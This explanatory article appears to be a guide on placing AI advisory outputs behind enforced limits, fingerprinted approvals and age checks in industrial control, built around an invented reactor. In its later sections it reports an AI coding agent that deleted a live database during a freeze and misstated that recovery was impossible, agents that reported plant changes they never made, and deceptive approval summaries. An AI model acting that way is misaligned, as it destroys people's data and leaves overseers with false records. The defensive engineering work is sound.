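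Reviewing every output individually can also miss patterns across outputs. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that proposed risk grades for manufacturing incidents. Quality staff approved each grade, and each looked reasonable. Bhandari's team noticed that one packaging site never received a "high" only after comparing several months of grades by site. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile", so it graded some packaging incidents too low. Someone needs to examine the outputs in bulk, whether or not a person approves each one.

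Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026, after drawing about 1,300 comments. *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The final version may not keep the ban on generative AI. Many respondents favoured allowing it in some form, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July, includes questions for experts about what safeguards could make that acceptable, whether any critical decisions would remain unsuitable despite every combination of safeguards and oversight, and how to manage uses where faults are hard to detect but could seriously harm patients.

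### Sorting the reactor's routes

If the hypothetical reactor made a medicinal ingredient, Annex 22 would apply to its temperature model once the annex came into force. Otherwise, the plant has to decide for itself which outputs may take effect without review. The table assumes that the reactor has a separate thermometer that the model does not use, and that reducing the feed always reduces the heat.

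| Use of the estimate | Severity and reversibility | Time available | Can software detect an error? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show 182 °C on the operator's screen | Low until someone acts on it | Not applicable | Yes, against the thermometer | Release, with uncertainty and age |
| Enter 182 °C in a log field marked "model estimate" | Moderate; a correction may not reach every copy | Hours | Yes, against the thermometer | Release, but never into the field for measured temperature |
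| Lower the feed rate by up to 2 per cent | Some lost production; reversible in minutes | Minutes | Yes, against the thermometer and flow meter | Release within fixed limits |
| Raise the feed rate | Possible overheating; nobody can take the material back out | Minutes | Partly; some of the heat appears only after the material is in | Operator reviews first |
| Start emergency cooling | A needless start spoils a batch; a missed one could wreck the vessel | Seconds | Yes, against the thermometer | Conventional shutdown acts on measured temperature; the model may request cooling but never block it |
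| Write "safe to continue" | Severe; may lead people to cancel other checks | Minutes to hours | No | Supervisor reviews first |
| Postpone an inspection | Possibly severe; reversible until damage occurs | Weeks | No | Engineer reviews first |

The two feed-rate commands use the same estimate and the same equipment, but the plant treats them differently because only the reduction is easy to undo. A lack of time should not by itself be a reason to let the model decide. In emergency cooling, for example, a simpler device can decide faster than the model, using a direct measurement.

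Each decision is valid only while the conditions it was based on still hold. If the separate thermometer fails, software can no longer check a reduction in feed, so that command should go to the operator until someone repairs the thermometer. The 2 per cent limit also needs a limit on the total change per hour, because ten permitted reductions in a row would lower the feed by 18 per cent.

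## Making uncertainty and age limits stop an action

The reactor plant shows the operator the estimate with its uncertainty and age. This design assumes that the operator will use both figures, which experiments only partly support. The plant's programs won't use the figures unless engineers turn them into limits that a machine enforces.

### What a warning does to its reader

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a language model's answers from their wording. Each of 301 participants in the United States read 40 questions with the model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Participants did not see the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which the researchers had extracted beforehand. GPT-3.5 and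 PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right.

When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Participants scored about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations therefore did not convey much of the information about likely errors contained in the models' own probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

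In a second experiment, the models began their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". This wording strongly affected participants' confidence. Participants also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them spot wrong answers. A long explanation may therefore partly undo an opening statement of uncertainty.

The researchers then simulated honest labelling by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' estimates became more realistic and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants also had to choose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and honest labelling did not make those choices more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33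 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions.

When the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers said in UC Irvine's announcement (2025) that developers could train these tools to give explanations that let users gauge uncertainty. That would be worth doing, but a user who rightly doubts an answer still needs something better to act on. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge and had nothing else to consult. A reactor operator with a separate thermometer is in a stronger position, provided that automation bias doesn't lead the operator to defer to the model instead of checking the thermometer.

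A program could block answers with low internal confidence without relying on a reader to judge them. But with an AUC of 0.75, a wrong answer would receive a higher confidence score than a right one about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better than the three in this study, but a plant would have to test them on its own data before relying on their confidence scores.

A barrier could instead hold an output only when the model declines to answer, but a model may guess rather than decline. For example, if a model answered 60 questions wrongly and declined another 40, the barrier would stop only the 40 and let all 60 wrong answers through. Before relying on such a barrier, a plant should measure how often its model guesses, using questions whose answers its engineers already know.

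### Status codes and timestamps

Industrial engineers have long dealt with readings that a program should not use. Many plants exchange data through OPC Unified Architecture (OPC UA), a standard maintained by the OPC Foundation. The foundation's *7.11 DataValue* specifies that each reading carries a status code and two timestamps.

The first two bits of the status code classify the reading as good (00), uncertain (01) or bad (10). The OPC Foundation's *7.38 StatusCode* requires a receiving program to check the code before using the value, to take care with uncertain values and never to use bad ones. It also requires the server to replace a bad value with a null, an empty entry, so that a program that skips the check has no number to use. Engineers still need to check how their own software handles a null, because a program that converts it to zero would calculate that the reactor is 190 °C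 below its limit and raise the feed rate.

An uncertain value still contains a number, so the reason for the uncertainty matters. The OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* has separate codes for cases such as a simulated value, a value overwritten by hand, a value with a possible calibration fault and the last good value before communication failed. A plant might reasonably show all four to an operator but not use any of them to raise the feed rate.

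A value labeled "good" may never have been checked, so a safeguard that relies on the label can fail open. A server that does not support status information must label every value good. According to *Status codes*, the industrial data platform Cognite also treats a missing code as good, although by default it leaves bad values out of its responses and can treat uncertain ones as bad. Before trusting a source's "good" label, engineers can disconnect a sensor and see whether the label changes.

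The codes also do not identify old data. The Foundation leaves that to the receiving program, which must check the timestamps. The source timestamp should show when the value or its status last changed at its origin. The server timestamp shows when the server last received the value or determined that it was accurate.

In the Foundation's example, a device checks a value every half-second but reports only changes, and it sent its last report three minutes ago. The server timestamp still advances every half-second because, on a working connection, the lack of a report means the value hasn't changed. A two-minute limit on the source timestamp would reject this value even though it is current. The same limit on the server timestamp would correctly accept it, as long as the connection is working.

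If a server loses contact with a sensor, it may keep the last good value and mark it uncertain. The value's timestamps then show when the source or server noticed the problem or last tried to recover, not when the measurement was taken. A program that subtracts either timestamp from the current time could treat an hour-old temperature as a few seconds old, so it should check the status first and calculate an age only for good values.

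The source of an AI estimate is the model, not the thermometer, so a model that recalculates every second from six-minute-old readings can give each estimate a fresh source timestamp. The plant should publish the measurement time of the oldest reading the model needs. The standard data packet has no separate field for this time or for an uncertainty such as "± 3 °C", but engineers can combine both with the estimate in one structured value. This prevents a program from pairing a new estimate with an old uncertainty.

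Calculations can also hide a bad status. Suppose a program requests a ten-minute average temperature, and the sensor was faulty for three of those minutes. Under the OPC Foundation's *5.4.3.2 StatusCode calculation*, the server compares the shares of the period with bad and good data against separate thresholds. The OPC Foundation's *4.2.1 General* sets both thresholds at 100 per cent by default. With 30 per cent bad data and 70 per cent good, neither threshold is met, so the server marks the average uncertain.

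An average with nine faulty minutes out of ten would also be uncertain. Under this lenient default, a program that accepts uncertain values could act on a single minute of good data. Lowering the threshold for bad data to 30 per cent would make even the first average bad. Engineers should check which edition of the rules their software follows. The latest edition, IEC's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025), clarified the percentages and changed how some calculations treat uncertain data, so older and newer software may label the same data differently.

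These rules cover standard calculations such as averages, so engineers have to write their own for an AI model. A cautious rule gives the estimate a status no better than that of its worst essential input. If the model can work without some of its sensors, its software could attach OPC UA's code for values derived from fewer good sources than required.

### The longest usable age

The plant can combine uncertainty and age in one test. The program may use the estimate to raise the feed rate only if

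value + 2 × uncertainty + fastest plausible rise × age < limit

Suppose the reactor can warm by at most 1 °C per minute. For the estimate on the operator's screen, the left side is 182 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 6 = 194 °C. This is above the limit of 190 °C, so the gate blocks the command. With brand-new readings, the left side would be 188 °C, which is 2 °C below the limit. The reactor could warm by that much in 2 minutes, so the estimate is usable only while its readings are less than 2 minutes old.

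| Estimate | Stated uncertainty | Age of readings | Highest plausible temperature | May the program raise the feed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182 °C | 3 °C | 0 minutes | 188 °C | Yes |
| 182 °C | 3 °C | 1 minute | 189 °C | Yes |
| 182 °C | 3 °C | 6 minutes | 194 °C | No |
| 182 °C | 6 °C | 0 minutes | 194 °C | No |
| 176 °C | 3 °C | 6 minutes | 188 °C | Yes |

The last row shows why a fixed age limit would be cruder. Readings taken 6 minutes ago are too old for a reactor near its limit but adequate for a cooler one.

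Using a multiplier of 2 assumes that the model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero. In that case, the true temperature at the time of measurement would exceed 188 °C about 2.3 per cent of the time. That may be tolerable when the conventional shutdown still acts on a measured temperature, but it would be far too high if this test were the last protection. A multiplier of 3 would reduce the figure to about 0.1 per cent, but the result would be 182 + 9 = 191 °C, so the program could not use this estimate even with new readings.

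The fastest plausible rise has to account for the heat that the extra feed will produce and for faults such as a loss of cooling, which records of normal operation may not contain. If the true maximum were 2 °C per minute, the estimate would be usable for only 1 minute. The age must run from the oldest essential reading until the program can next check the temperature and reverse the command. If the program can't do that until a minute after it acts, the readings must be less than 1 minute old when it acts.

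The test is most vulnerable to a model that understates its uncertainty. Suppose the true standard uncertainty is 6 °C, but the model reports 3 °C. The chance that the reactor was already above 190 °C at the time of measurement is then about 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 260 if the model's figure were right. The gate would still allow the command for almost 2 minutes. Given the true figure of 6 °C, it would have refused immediately, as the fourth row of the table shows. Overstated uncertainty causes needless rejections. For example, a reported figure of 4 °C would make the gate reject every estimate of 182 °C.

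In the question-answering experiments, Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, whereas GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident on trivia. The plant can check its own model by comparing estimates with the separate thermometer. If the thermometer's error is small, about 95 of 100 estimates should fall within 6 °C of its readings. If only 80 do, the engineers should increase the uncertainty that the gate uses, even if the model reports less. The comparisons need to cover start-ups, faults and different batches, because 100 readings from one afternoon of steady operation will share many errors.

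The test should run in ordinary program code outside the model. Du and colleagues advise treating an AI agent that controls instruments as a fallible operator, because it may misread or misapply a limit that exists only in its written instructions. They recommend enforcing limits in a device's built-in software or the control system where possible, and otherwise in the code of the agent's tools.

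People who write the estimate in a log or handover note need to give an expiry time instead of an age, because an age is correct only at the moment someone writes it down. An operator's approval of a command needs an expiry time for the same reason. If the readings date from 14:00, the person writing the note can put "182 °C, not for raising the feed after 14:02". The note must include the use, because an estimate that is too old to justify a higher feed rate may still be useful for studying the batch later.

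### Dropping out of remote control

A gate that refuses new commands does not cancel the last one it accepted. If the program raised the feed rate at 14:01 and then lost its temperature readings, the controller could keep the higher rate indefinitely. Many industrial controllers have a protection against this, which engineers developed in case a supervising computer stopped working.

These controllers communicate over a fieldbus, a digital network that connects instruments and control equipment. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000) describes several controller modes. In automatic mode, the operator enters the setpoint and the controller works to hold it. In remote cascade mode, a supervising computer supplies the setpoint. In remote output mode, the computer sets the controller's output, such as a valve position. In manual mode, the operator sets the output.

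The supervising computer has to keep renewing its setpoint. According to Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual*, if no renewal arrives within a time limit, the setpoint's status becomes bad and the controller leaves remote mode, which engineers call mode shedding. They choose in advance whether the controller drops to automatic, manual or another permitted mode, and whether it may return by itself. With "normal return", the controller's target mode stays the same, so it can resume remote control when good updates come back. With "no return", the target mode changes too, and someone has to select remote control again.

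For an AI program that can raise a reactor's feed rate, "no return" is probably the better choice, since it gives someone a reason to find out why the updates stopped. The plant also needs to test which setpoint the controller holds after shedding. If the controller keeps the last one the program wrote, shedding will end the program's control but leave the higher feed rate in place. The engineers would need separate logic to restore a safe rate.

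The timeout detects when the program stops writing, but not when it relies on old data. A faulty program can write the same setpoint every second, using a temperature from an hour ago, and the timer will never run out. Rosemount warns that the controller will drop out of remote mode unless the computer writes a setpoint with a good status within the allowed time. The plant can therefore make old data trigger the timeout by requiring the program to either mark its setpoint bad or stop writing when an estimate fails the age test.

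If the program stops writing, the controller's timeout adds to the delay. With a 2-minute age limit and a 30-second timeout, the controller could follow an outdated setpoint until the readings were two and a half minutes old. To keep the total within 2 minutes, the program would have to stop writing when the readings were 90 seconds old.

### The silent alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread across eight US states and into Canada. No AI was involved, but two monitoring tools failed while people were relying on them. One was a state estimator, a program that calculates the condition of the whole grid from scattered measurements, run by MISO, the organisation that coordinated the regional grid. Inaccurate input data made it ineffective from 12:15, and the contents list of EZ-pdh's *Systems Failure Anatomy of a Blackout* gives its recovery time as 16:04.

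The other tool was the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. Its operators received no new alarms after 14:14, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report by NERC, the body responsible for the grid's reliability standards. They began to suspect that the alarm software had failed more than 90 minutes later. Until then they relied on it to warn them of trouble, and the lack of new alarms looked the same as it would have if the grid had no problems.

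High-voltage lines in Ohio tripped, meaning that they disconnected automatically, between 15:05 and 15:41, but the operators did not begin to doubt their alarms until after 15:44. NERC held the operators partly responsible for not recognising the failure, but noted that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to tell MISO when it lost a critical control-room function. If the operators had known of the failure, they could have warned MISO and neighbouring companies to watch FirstEnergy's lines more closely.

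Better software alone might not have prevented the blackout. EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* also lists FirstEnergy's failure to trim trees that short-circuited three of its high-capacity lines as a cause. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable, and its main demand was mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties.

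Still, an age limit could have exposed the alarm failure within minutes. For example, an alarm system can send a test message every minute to a separate device, which displays "alarms not working" if two messages in a row fail to arrive. The device has to be separate because failed alarm software cannot be trusted to report its own failure. The same applies to an AI model that monitors for faults and alerts operators only when it finds one. If the model stops running, operators can't distinguish that from an absence of faults unless something else checks that it is still working. The plant also needs a rule for what to do when the warning appears, such as whom to call and which activities to stop.

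### What strict limits cost

Strict limits can interrupt healthy equipment. Suppose the reactor's program sends an update every 30 seconds and 1 per cent of updates get lost at random. If the controller drops out of remote control after one missing update, it will do so about 29 times a day. If it waits for two missing updates in a row, it will drop out about twice a week, and if it waits for three, about once a year. Real network faults tend to come in bursts, so the rates in an actual plant would differ, but allowing one or two more missing updates can prevent most of the needless interruptions.

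Waiting longer uses up some of the safety margin. At 1 °C per minute, the reactor could warm by another half a degree with each additional 30 seconds. If the timer is too short, Rosemount advises engineers to "increase the value". This is reasonable advice for preventing needless interruptions, but the timeout must stay within the limit calculated for the reactor. If the network needs a longer timeout than that, the plant should improve the network or stop using the estimate to raise the feed rate.

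People can also learn to ignore frequent interruptions. With 29 false drops a day and one real fault a month, an operator who restores remote control without checking the cause would be right about 870 times for every mistake. But the same habit would defeat the protection during the real fault. The plant should therefore record the cause of each drop and treat a high rate of false drops as a defect in the barrier.

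Falling back to another mode also has risks. If one supervising computer serves 40 controllers and fails, all 40 may drop to manual at once and leave an operator to adjust 40 valves by hand. Dropping to automatic is usually easier to manage because each controller keeps holding a setpoint, but it is safe only if the setpoint is safe and the controller's own measurement still works. A bad measurement forces Rosemount's controller into manual mode.

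Manufacturers offer ways to relax the rules. Yokogawa's controller has an option called "Use Uncertain as Good", which prevents an uncertain measurement from changing its mode. This may suit a water tank whose sensor often reports slightly reduced accuracy. On the reactor, the same option could let the controller keep using the last temperature it received before a cable failed.

The plant can avoid some of these drawbacks by applying the strictest limits only to the riskiest commands, so that an estimate too old to justify a higher feed rate could still justify a small reduction. The screen can also warn the operator when the readings are 1 minute old, before the gate starts blocking commands at 2 minutes, which leaves time to restore the data or take a manual reading.

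## Separating the advisory system from the control system

In the invented plant, a second program with its own connection to the feed controller could raise the feed rate without running the test of uncertainty and age. A safer design gives the AI model no connection to the controller and sends everything it proposes through a single path that checks it.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommended a similar separation in their voluntary December 2025 guidance. Plants should push copies of their data to the AI system rather than give it persistent access to the plant's network. Data going to business networks should travel one way, through a staging area that keeps an audit log. The agencies also advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to make sure every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

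In a fictional worked example of predictive maintenance, a company wants 30 days' warning before an industrial generator fails. A machine learning model with read-only access to plant data recommends when to take equipment out of service, and engineers put the recommendation through their existing process for approving changes. A statistical check looks for outliers in the predictions, and a log records the inputs, outputs and times.

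A wrong prediction can't stop this generator, because the model has no connection to its controls. The separation also has little downside, since a day's delay hardly matters to a forecast made 30 days ahead. The only risk the agencies list for this case is replacing equipment too early. Missing a failure could be worse than that if staff had cut back their routine inspections because of the model, and separating the networks doesn't protect against this.

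A plant can fall back to manual operation only if its staff still know how to run it that way. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode those skills, so a plant should practise running without the model before an incident requires it.

A connection that starts inside the plant can still bring data in. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partners in January 2026, calls for every connection to start from inside the plant's network, which keeps outsiders from connecting directly. But a program in the plant that requests a new setpoint from a cloud service every minute complies with this rule and still lets unreviewed advice reach the equipment.

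### A one-way channel out and a checked way back

Some plant owners will want advice to reach the equipment without anyone retyping it. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in chemical and similar plants, has a design for this. Its *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* dates the overall concept, NAMUR Open Architecture (NE 175), to July 2020 and the document on the return path, Verification of Request (NE 178), to March 2025.

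The architecture leaves the existing control system in place and adds monitoring and optimisation software beside it. A data diode, a one-way channel, carries readings out to that software. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) write in *An Edge-Native Industrial Verification of Request System* that building a diode from standard industrial networking software can make the one-way flow hard to enforce strictly.

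Anything the advisory system sends back to the control system must go through Verification of Request. Valve World Expo lists its steps as authentication and authorisation, verification, mapping, acceptance and mapping verification. Zhao and colleagues, who built a working version on a single industrial computer, also count the queue between mapping and acceptance as a step.

Suppose the invented reactor takes two feeds, A and B, in the ratio 1:3, as in one of Zhao and colleagues' sample rule sets. Pump A runs at 8 kW and pump B at 24 kW, and flow is proportional to power. The production program now sits outside the control system. It reads the estimate of 182 °C and requests 10 per cent more feed.

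1. Authentication and authorisation: the server checks the program's certificate and password, then checks whether its role allows it to change the feed on this reactor. In the sample access list, one unit's operators may adjust its flow but not its motor speed.
2. Verification: the server checks that the request is complete. The sample rules require a description, at least one parameter, a modification and a positive priority.
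3. Mapping: the program doesn't need to know which pumps supply the reactor. The server finds the rule for flow adjustments, which names the two pump settings to change and limits them to less than 20 kW for A and 30 kW for B. If no rule matches, the request fails. Otherwise it joins the queue.
4. Acceptance: the server checks whether the plant is ready. The sample rules require that the equipment is available and idle, that there are no warnings and that key staff are present. A reactor in production isn't idle, so this plant would have to specify a different operating mode.
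5. Mapping verification: the server calculates the new settings, 8.8 and 26.4 kW, and compares them with the limits. Both pass, so it sends them to the controller.

If the program had requested 30 per cent more, pump B would have needed 31.2 kW. The server would then have rejected the whole request, because changing pump A alone would change the ratio.

The request for 10 per cent more feed passes every step, even though it could overheat the reactor and is based on readings that are six minutes old. None of the sample rules covers temperature or the age of readings, so the plant has to add its own. The server could run the uncertainty and age test during mapping verification, and would then reject this request.

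The final step can also use evidence that the requester did not supply. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich) demonstrates this with a water tank. When outside software asks to close the inlet valve, the server reads the level sensor and refuses if the water is below the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum levels.

The queue makes it more important to check each request's age. Zhao and colleagues store waiting requests in a database so that a power cut doesn't erase them, but a request could then outlast the conditions that justified it. Their example of a valid request was created more than 13 minutes before the system received it. This delay did no harm in a laboratory test of a stirring motor, but the reactor's estimate is usable for less than 2 minutes. The server should check the age immediately before it writes the new settings and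 discard any request that has expired.

A request can pass these steps without anyone reviewing it. Pakala and Diedrich explain that, under NE 178, acceptance should be automated, without human involvement. The sample rule about key staff checks only that they are present, not that they have looked at the request. Because the plant requires an operator to review any increase in feed, it would have to make the operator's approval a condition of acceptance.

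Zhao and colleagues also let optimisation software on the verification computer skip authentication and authorisation, because they trust it by default. A plant should not extend this exemption to an AI model, because an exempt model could request any change that the mapping rules allow.

In laboratory tests, the system carried out one valid request and responded correctly to seven faulty cases, including an unauthorised user and a value outside its limits. These tests show that each check can work, but they don't show how well the system handles a badly written rule. Zhao and colleagues note that industry has not yet fully implemented NE 178's mechanism.

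### Narrow write access at the Advanced Photon Source

The accelerator at the Advanced Photon Source is harder to divide because every beamline depends on the same machine and control system. Du and colleagues therefore rely on restricting what an AI agent can write.

One recommended safeguard is a dedicated EPICS gateway, a server between the AI agent's computer and the control system. By default, the gateway allows the agent only to read a named set of channels. Staff then grant write access to the few channels a task needs. The gateway can also log the agent's traffic and limit how fast it sends commands. Changing the agent's code can't lift these restrictions, as long as its computer has no other connection to the control system.

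Two permitted users could still send conflicting commands to the same equipment. To prevent this, Du and colleagues recommend a shared lock that lets only its current holder change the equipment while other requests wait or fail. The lock should expire safely if its holder crashes, and an operator should be able to revoke it. It works best in the control system or the equipment's firmware (its built-in software), where it also applies to people and scripts that bypass the agent's tools.

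The gateway and lock are recommendations, and the accelerator's present arrangement is simpler. Its agents run on the Osprey platform, mostly with read-only access. Where they can write, the software checks each command against a list of allowed channels and each channel's limit. Agents change settings only in well-defined measurement procedures, such as an existing routine that scans a magnet in the injector. Osprey does not yet resolve conflicts between agents. Du and colleagues say this hasn't been a practical problem with so little write access, but they expect it will need fixing as agents gain autonomy.

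### Instructions and enforced limits

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent from the software company Replit under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. But the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Lemkin's posts, which Fortune (2025) reported. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he then recovered it himself.

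The freeze evidently left the agent with write access. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware quoted him. He also announced work on a planning-only mode, which would give comparable protection only if it withdrew the agent's write permission, because the agent could break another instruction as it broke the freeze.

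An instruction not to send unsafe commands relies on the same model that sends them, so a single error can make the model fail to follow the instruction and send an unsafe command. A limit in firmware or the control system works whatever the model does. Engineers can test it with values above and below it, and it can also apply to every sender. *Lightfall* (2026) describes a control platform for X-ray beamlines on which device controllers and separate hardware safety systems refuse unsafe commands, whether they come from a language model, a person or another program.

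*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) provides evidence of how often enforced limits matter. Language-model agents adjusted a real air-handling plant of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. Each agent had a goal, such as raising the temperature of a test chamber, and permission to change one setpoint. Every command passed through fixed code that checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed anything. The code also limited the size and frequency of changes.

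Over 14 runs, the code refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen were for a setpoint the agent was not allowed to change, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. This rate is probably higher than it would be in normal use, because the researchers didn't tell the agents which setpoint they could change or what its limits were. Many of the refused commands made some engineering sense. Eleven were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. The agents still brought the temperature or humidity into the target range in 12 of the runs.

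The agents' reports were less reliable than the controls. In at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent issued no commands for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. An operator who relied on that agent's account would have believed the plant was running at settings it never had. Joo and Kim conclude that the official record should be the safety code's log, not the agent's account.

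A command can stay within every enforced limit and still be a bad one. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes recipes for a machine that builds mirrors from thin layers. The control software restricts what the agent can do to the machine, but it has no model of how the layers form. Project policy sets several rules about the process that the machine doesn't enforce, including limits on layer thickness and on how fast the power may rise. The reactor has the same weakness if its only limits are on pump power, because a feed rate that is safe for the pumps can still overheat the vessel.

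### Delay, maintenance and pressure for a permanent connection

Separating the two systems adds delay. Suppose exporting the reactor's data takes 30 seconds, running the model takes 20, and checking and queuing the request takes 40. The estimate is usable for 2 minutes, so only 30 seconds are left for an operator to review the command and for the controller to act. If that is too short for a proper review, the plant needs fresher data or a cooler reactor before it can use the model to raise the feed.

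The plant should also update and retest the rules whenever it changes the equipment they describe, because the server rejects a request that has no rule but can't detect an outdated rule. For example, if engineers replace pump A with a model that delivers twice as much flow per kilowatt, the 20 kW limit will allow twice as much feed as they intended.

Limits can also hinder legitimate work. In one of Joo and Kim's tasks, the agent had to raise the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C, but the limit on total change allowed a rise of only about 0.5 °C. That was enough to reach the target range, which began at 0.3 °C, but not the stated goal. In one run, the agent kept asking for more than the limit allowed, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

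These drawbacks create pressure for a faster, permanent connection. Google, for example, gave its model direct control of data-centre cooling to save operators effort. Equipment suppliers may also want a connection that stays open for remote support.

The NCSC advises opening connections only when needed, where possible, and routing outside access through a secure gateway in a separate part of the network. It also asks for a written business case that states the benefit, the acceptable risk, any new dependence on outside services, and the senior person accountable for the risk. These measures make it harder for a temporary connection to become permanent because nobody closed it.

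Verification of Request is a permanent, though narrow, path from outside software back into the plant. Each mapping rule that engineers add lets that software request another kind of change, so the path can gradually widen. If every rule had an expiry date, someone would have to justify keeping it.

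## Approving a single command

In the invented plant, an operator must approve every increase in the reactor's feed. The checking server can refuse a request that lacks this approval, but it must be able to check exactly what the operator approved and whether the approval still applies. Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a specific target and change and to the conditions under which it is valid, then rechecking it before execution.

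### What an approval should name

The production program has requested 10 per cent more feed. A prompt that reads "Raise feed by 10 per cent?" doesn't show which pumps will change or their current settings. A better prompt would read "Reactor 1: pump A from 8 to 8.8 kW, pump B from 24 to 26.4 kW, valid until 14:02".

The starting values matter because someone else may have changed them. Suppose another operator has just manually raised the feed by 10 per cent. The program's request would then take pump B to about 29 kW, which would pass the limit check because the pump's limit is 30 kW. An approval that names both values would fail, because pump B is no longer running at 24 kW.

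Software can also do more than the approval named. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories about products that had acted outside an approval or policy. In 12 of them, the product did something beyond what the approval named, displayed or recorded, even though nothing had changed since the approval. Checking for changes before execution would not have prevented these failures. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after a change to something it depended on, such as a script or a configuration entry. The selection contains only failures, so it doesn't show how common such faults are.

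The approval prompt is another weak point if the AI model writes it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind anticipating attacks that show a reviewer a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. The checking server should therefore generate the prompt from the command it is about to send and show the model's explanation separately.

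Software can ensure that the command it runs exactly matches the one approved by using a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the command's contents. *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that queries a company's database and builds dashboards from the results. Before a real query runs, the software calculates a fingerprint from the tool's name and its exact arguments, then waits for approval. If the model changes anything, even a date range, the fingerprint changes and the software must ask again. Each approval works for one call, whether it succeeds or fails.

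The model can't approve its own query by adding a field such as "confirmed". The software leaves such fields out of the fingerprint and adds its own confirmation only after finding a matching approval. In tests, all three operations that needed approval paused to wait for it, and changing the arguments required a new approval. The mechanism also worked in an ordinary task, where the model's first query failed and the corrected query needed a second approval.

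### An approval that goes out of date

A fingerprint shows that the command is the same, but the reactor may have changed. Suppose the sensor readings date from 14:00 and the request reaches the operator at 14:01:30. The operator checks the separate thermometer and approves the request at 14:01:45. At that moment, the highest plausible temperature is 182 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 1.75 = 189.75 °C, just below the limit of 190 °C.

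Another program then holds the lock on the pumps for two minutes. When the command reaches the front of the queue at 14:03:45, its fingerprint still matches, but the highest plausible temperature is now 191.75 °C. The server should therefore not carry out the command, even though the operator was right to approve it at 14:01:45.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, data changes after a program checks it but before the program uses the result. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines a version in which a language model approves actions for a system that keeps changing while the approved action waits to run. The timing experiment uses approvals that are correct when given, to separate errors of judgement from failures caused by delay, which even a perfect reviewer can't prevent.

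The plant needs both an expiry time and a new check immediately before the write. If a cooling pump fails at 14:01:50, the approval is still valid until 14:02, but a check of the current alarms would stop the command. The expiry time covers conditions the server cannot measure. New readings at 14:03 might show a cooler reactor and pass the temperature test, but the operator may have relied on a colleague's assurance that nobody would open the sampling valve for the next few minutes. The server should therefore request a new approval after 14:02, even if the new readings pass.

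Some time always passes between the last check and the write. The server can keep this delay short by doing both while it holds the lock on the pumps. If the write follows within a second, the reactor warms by less than 0.02 °C in between.

The system should deny a command if nobody answers the request to approve it. Anthropic's *Hooks as approval gates*, a guide to controlling the coding agent Claude Code, explains that when the agent runs with nobody present to answer, it denies any call that needs approval.

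### A multi-stage experiment at the Advanced Light Source

The Osprey platform, which the Advanced Photon Source uses for its accelerator, comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Before it runs any tool, Osprey writes a complete plan with the inputs and outputs of every step (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025, *Osprey*). In planning mode, an operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Osprey separates read-only analysis from write-enabled operations, which can change the machine and require human approval under its policy. It saves its state while it waits for an answer, so it can resume after a long pause, which makes an expiry time more important.

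*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with this system at the laboratory's Advanced Light Source. The accelerator supplies light to more than 40 beamlines, which typically all lose at least 30 minutes whenever the beam is interrupted. The experiment involved undulators, magnets with an adjustable gap that affects both the electron beam and the light it produces.

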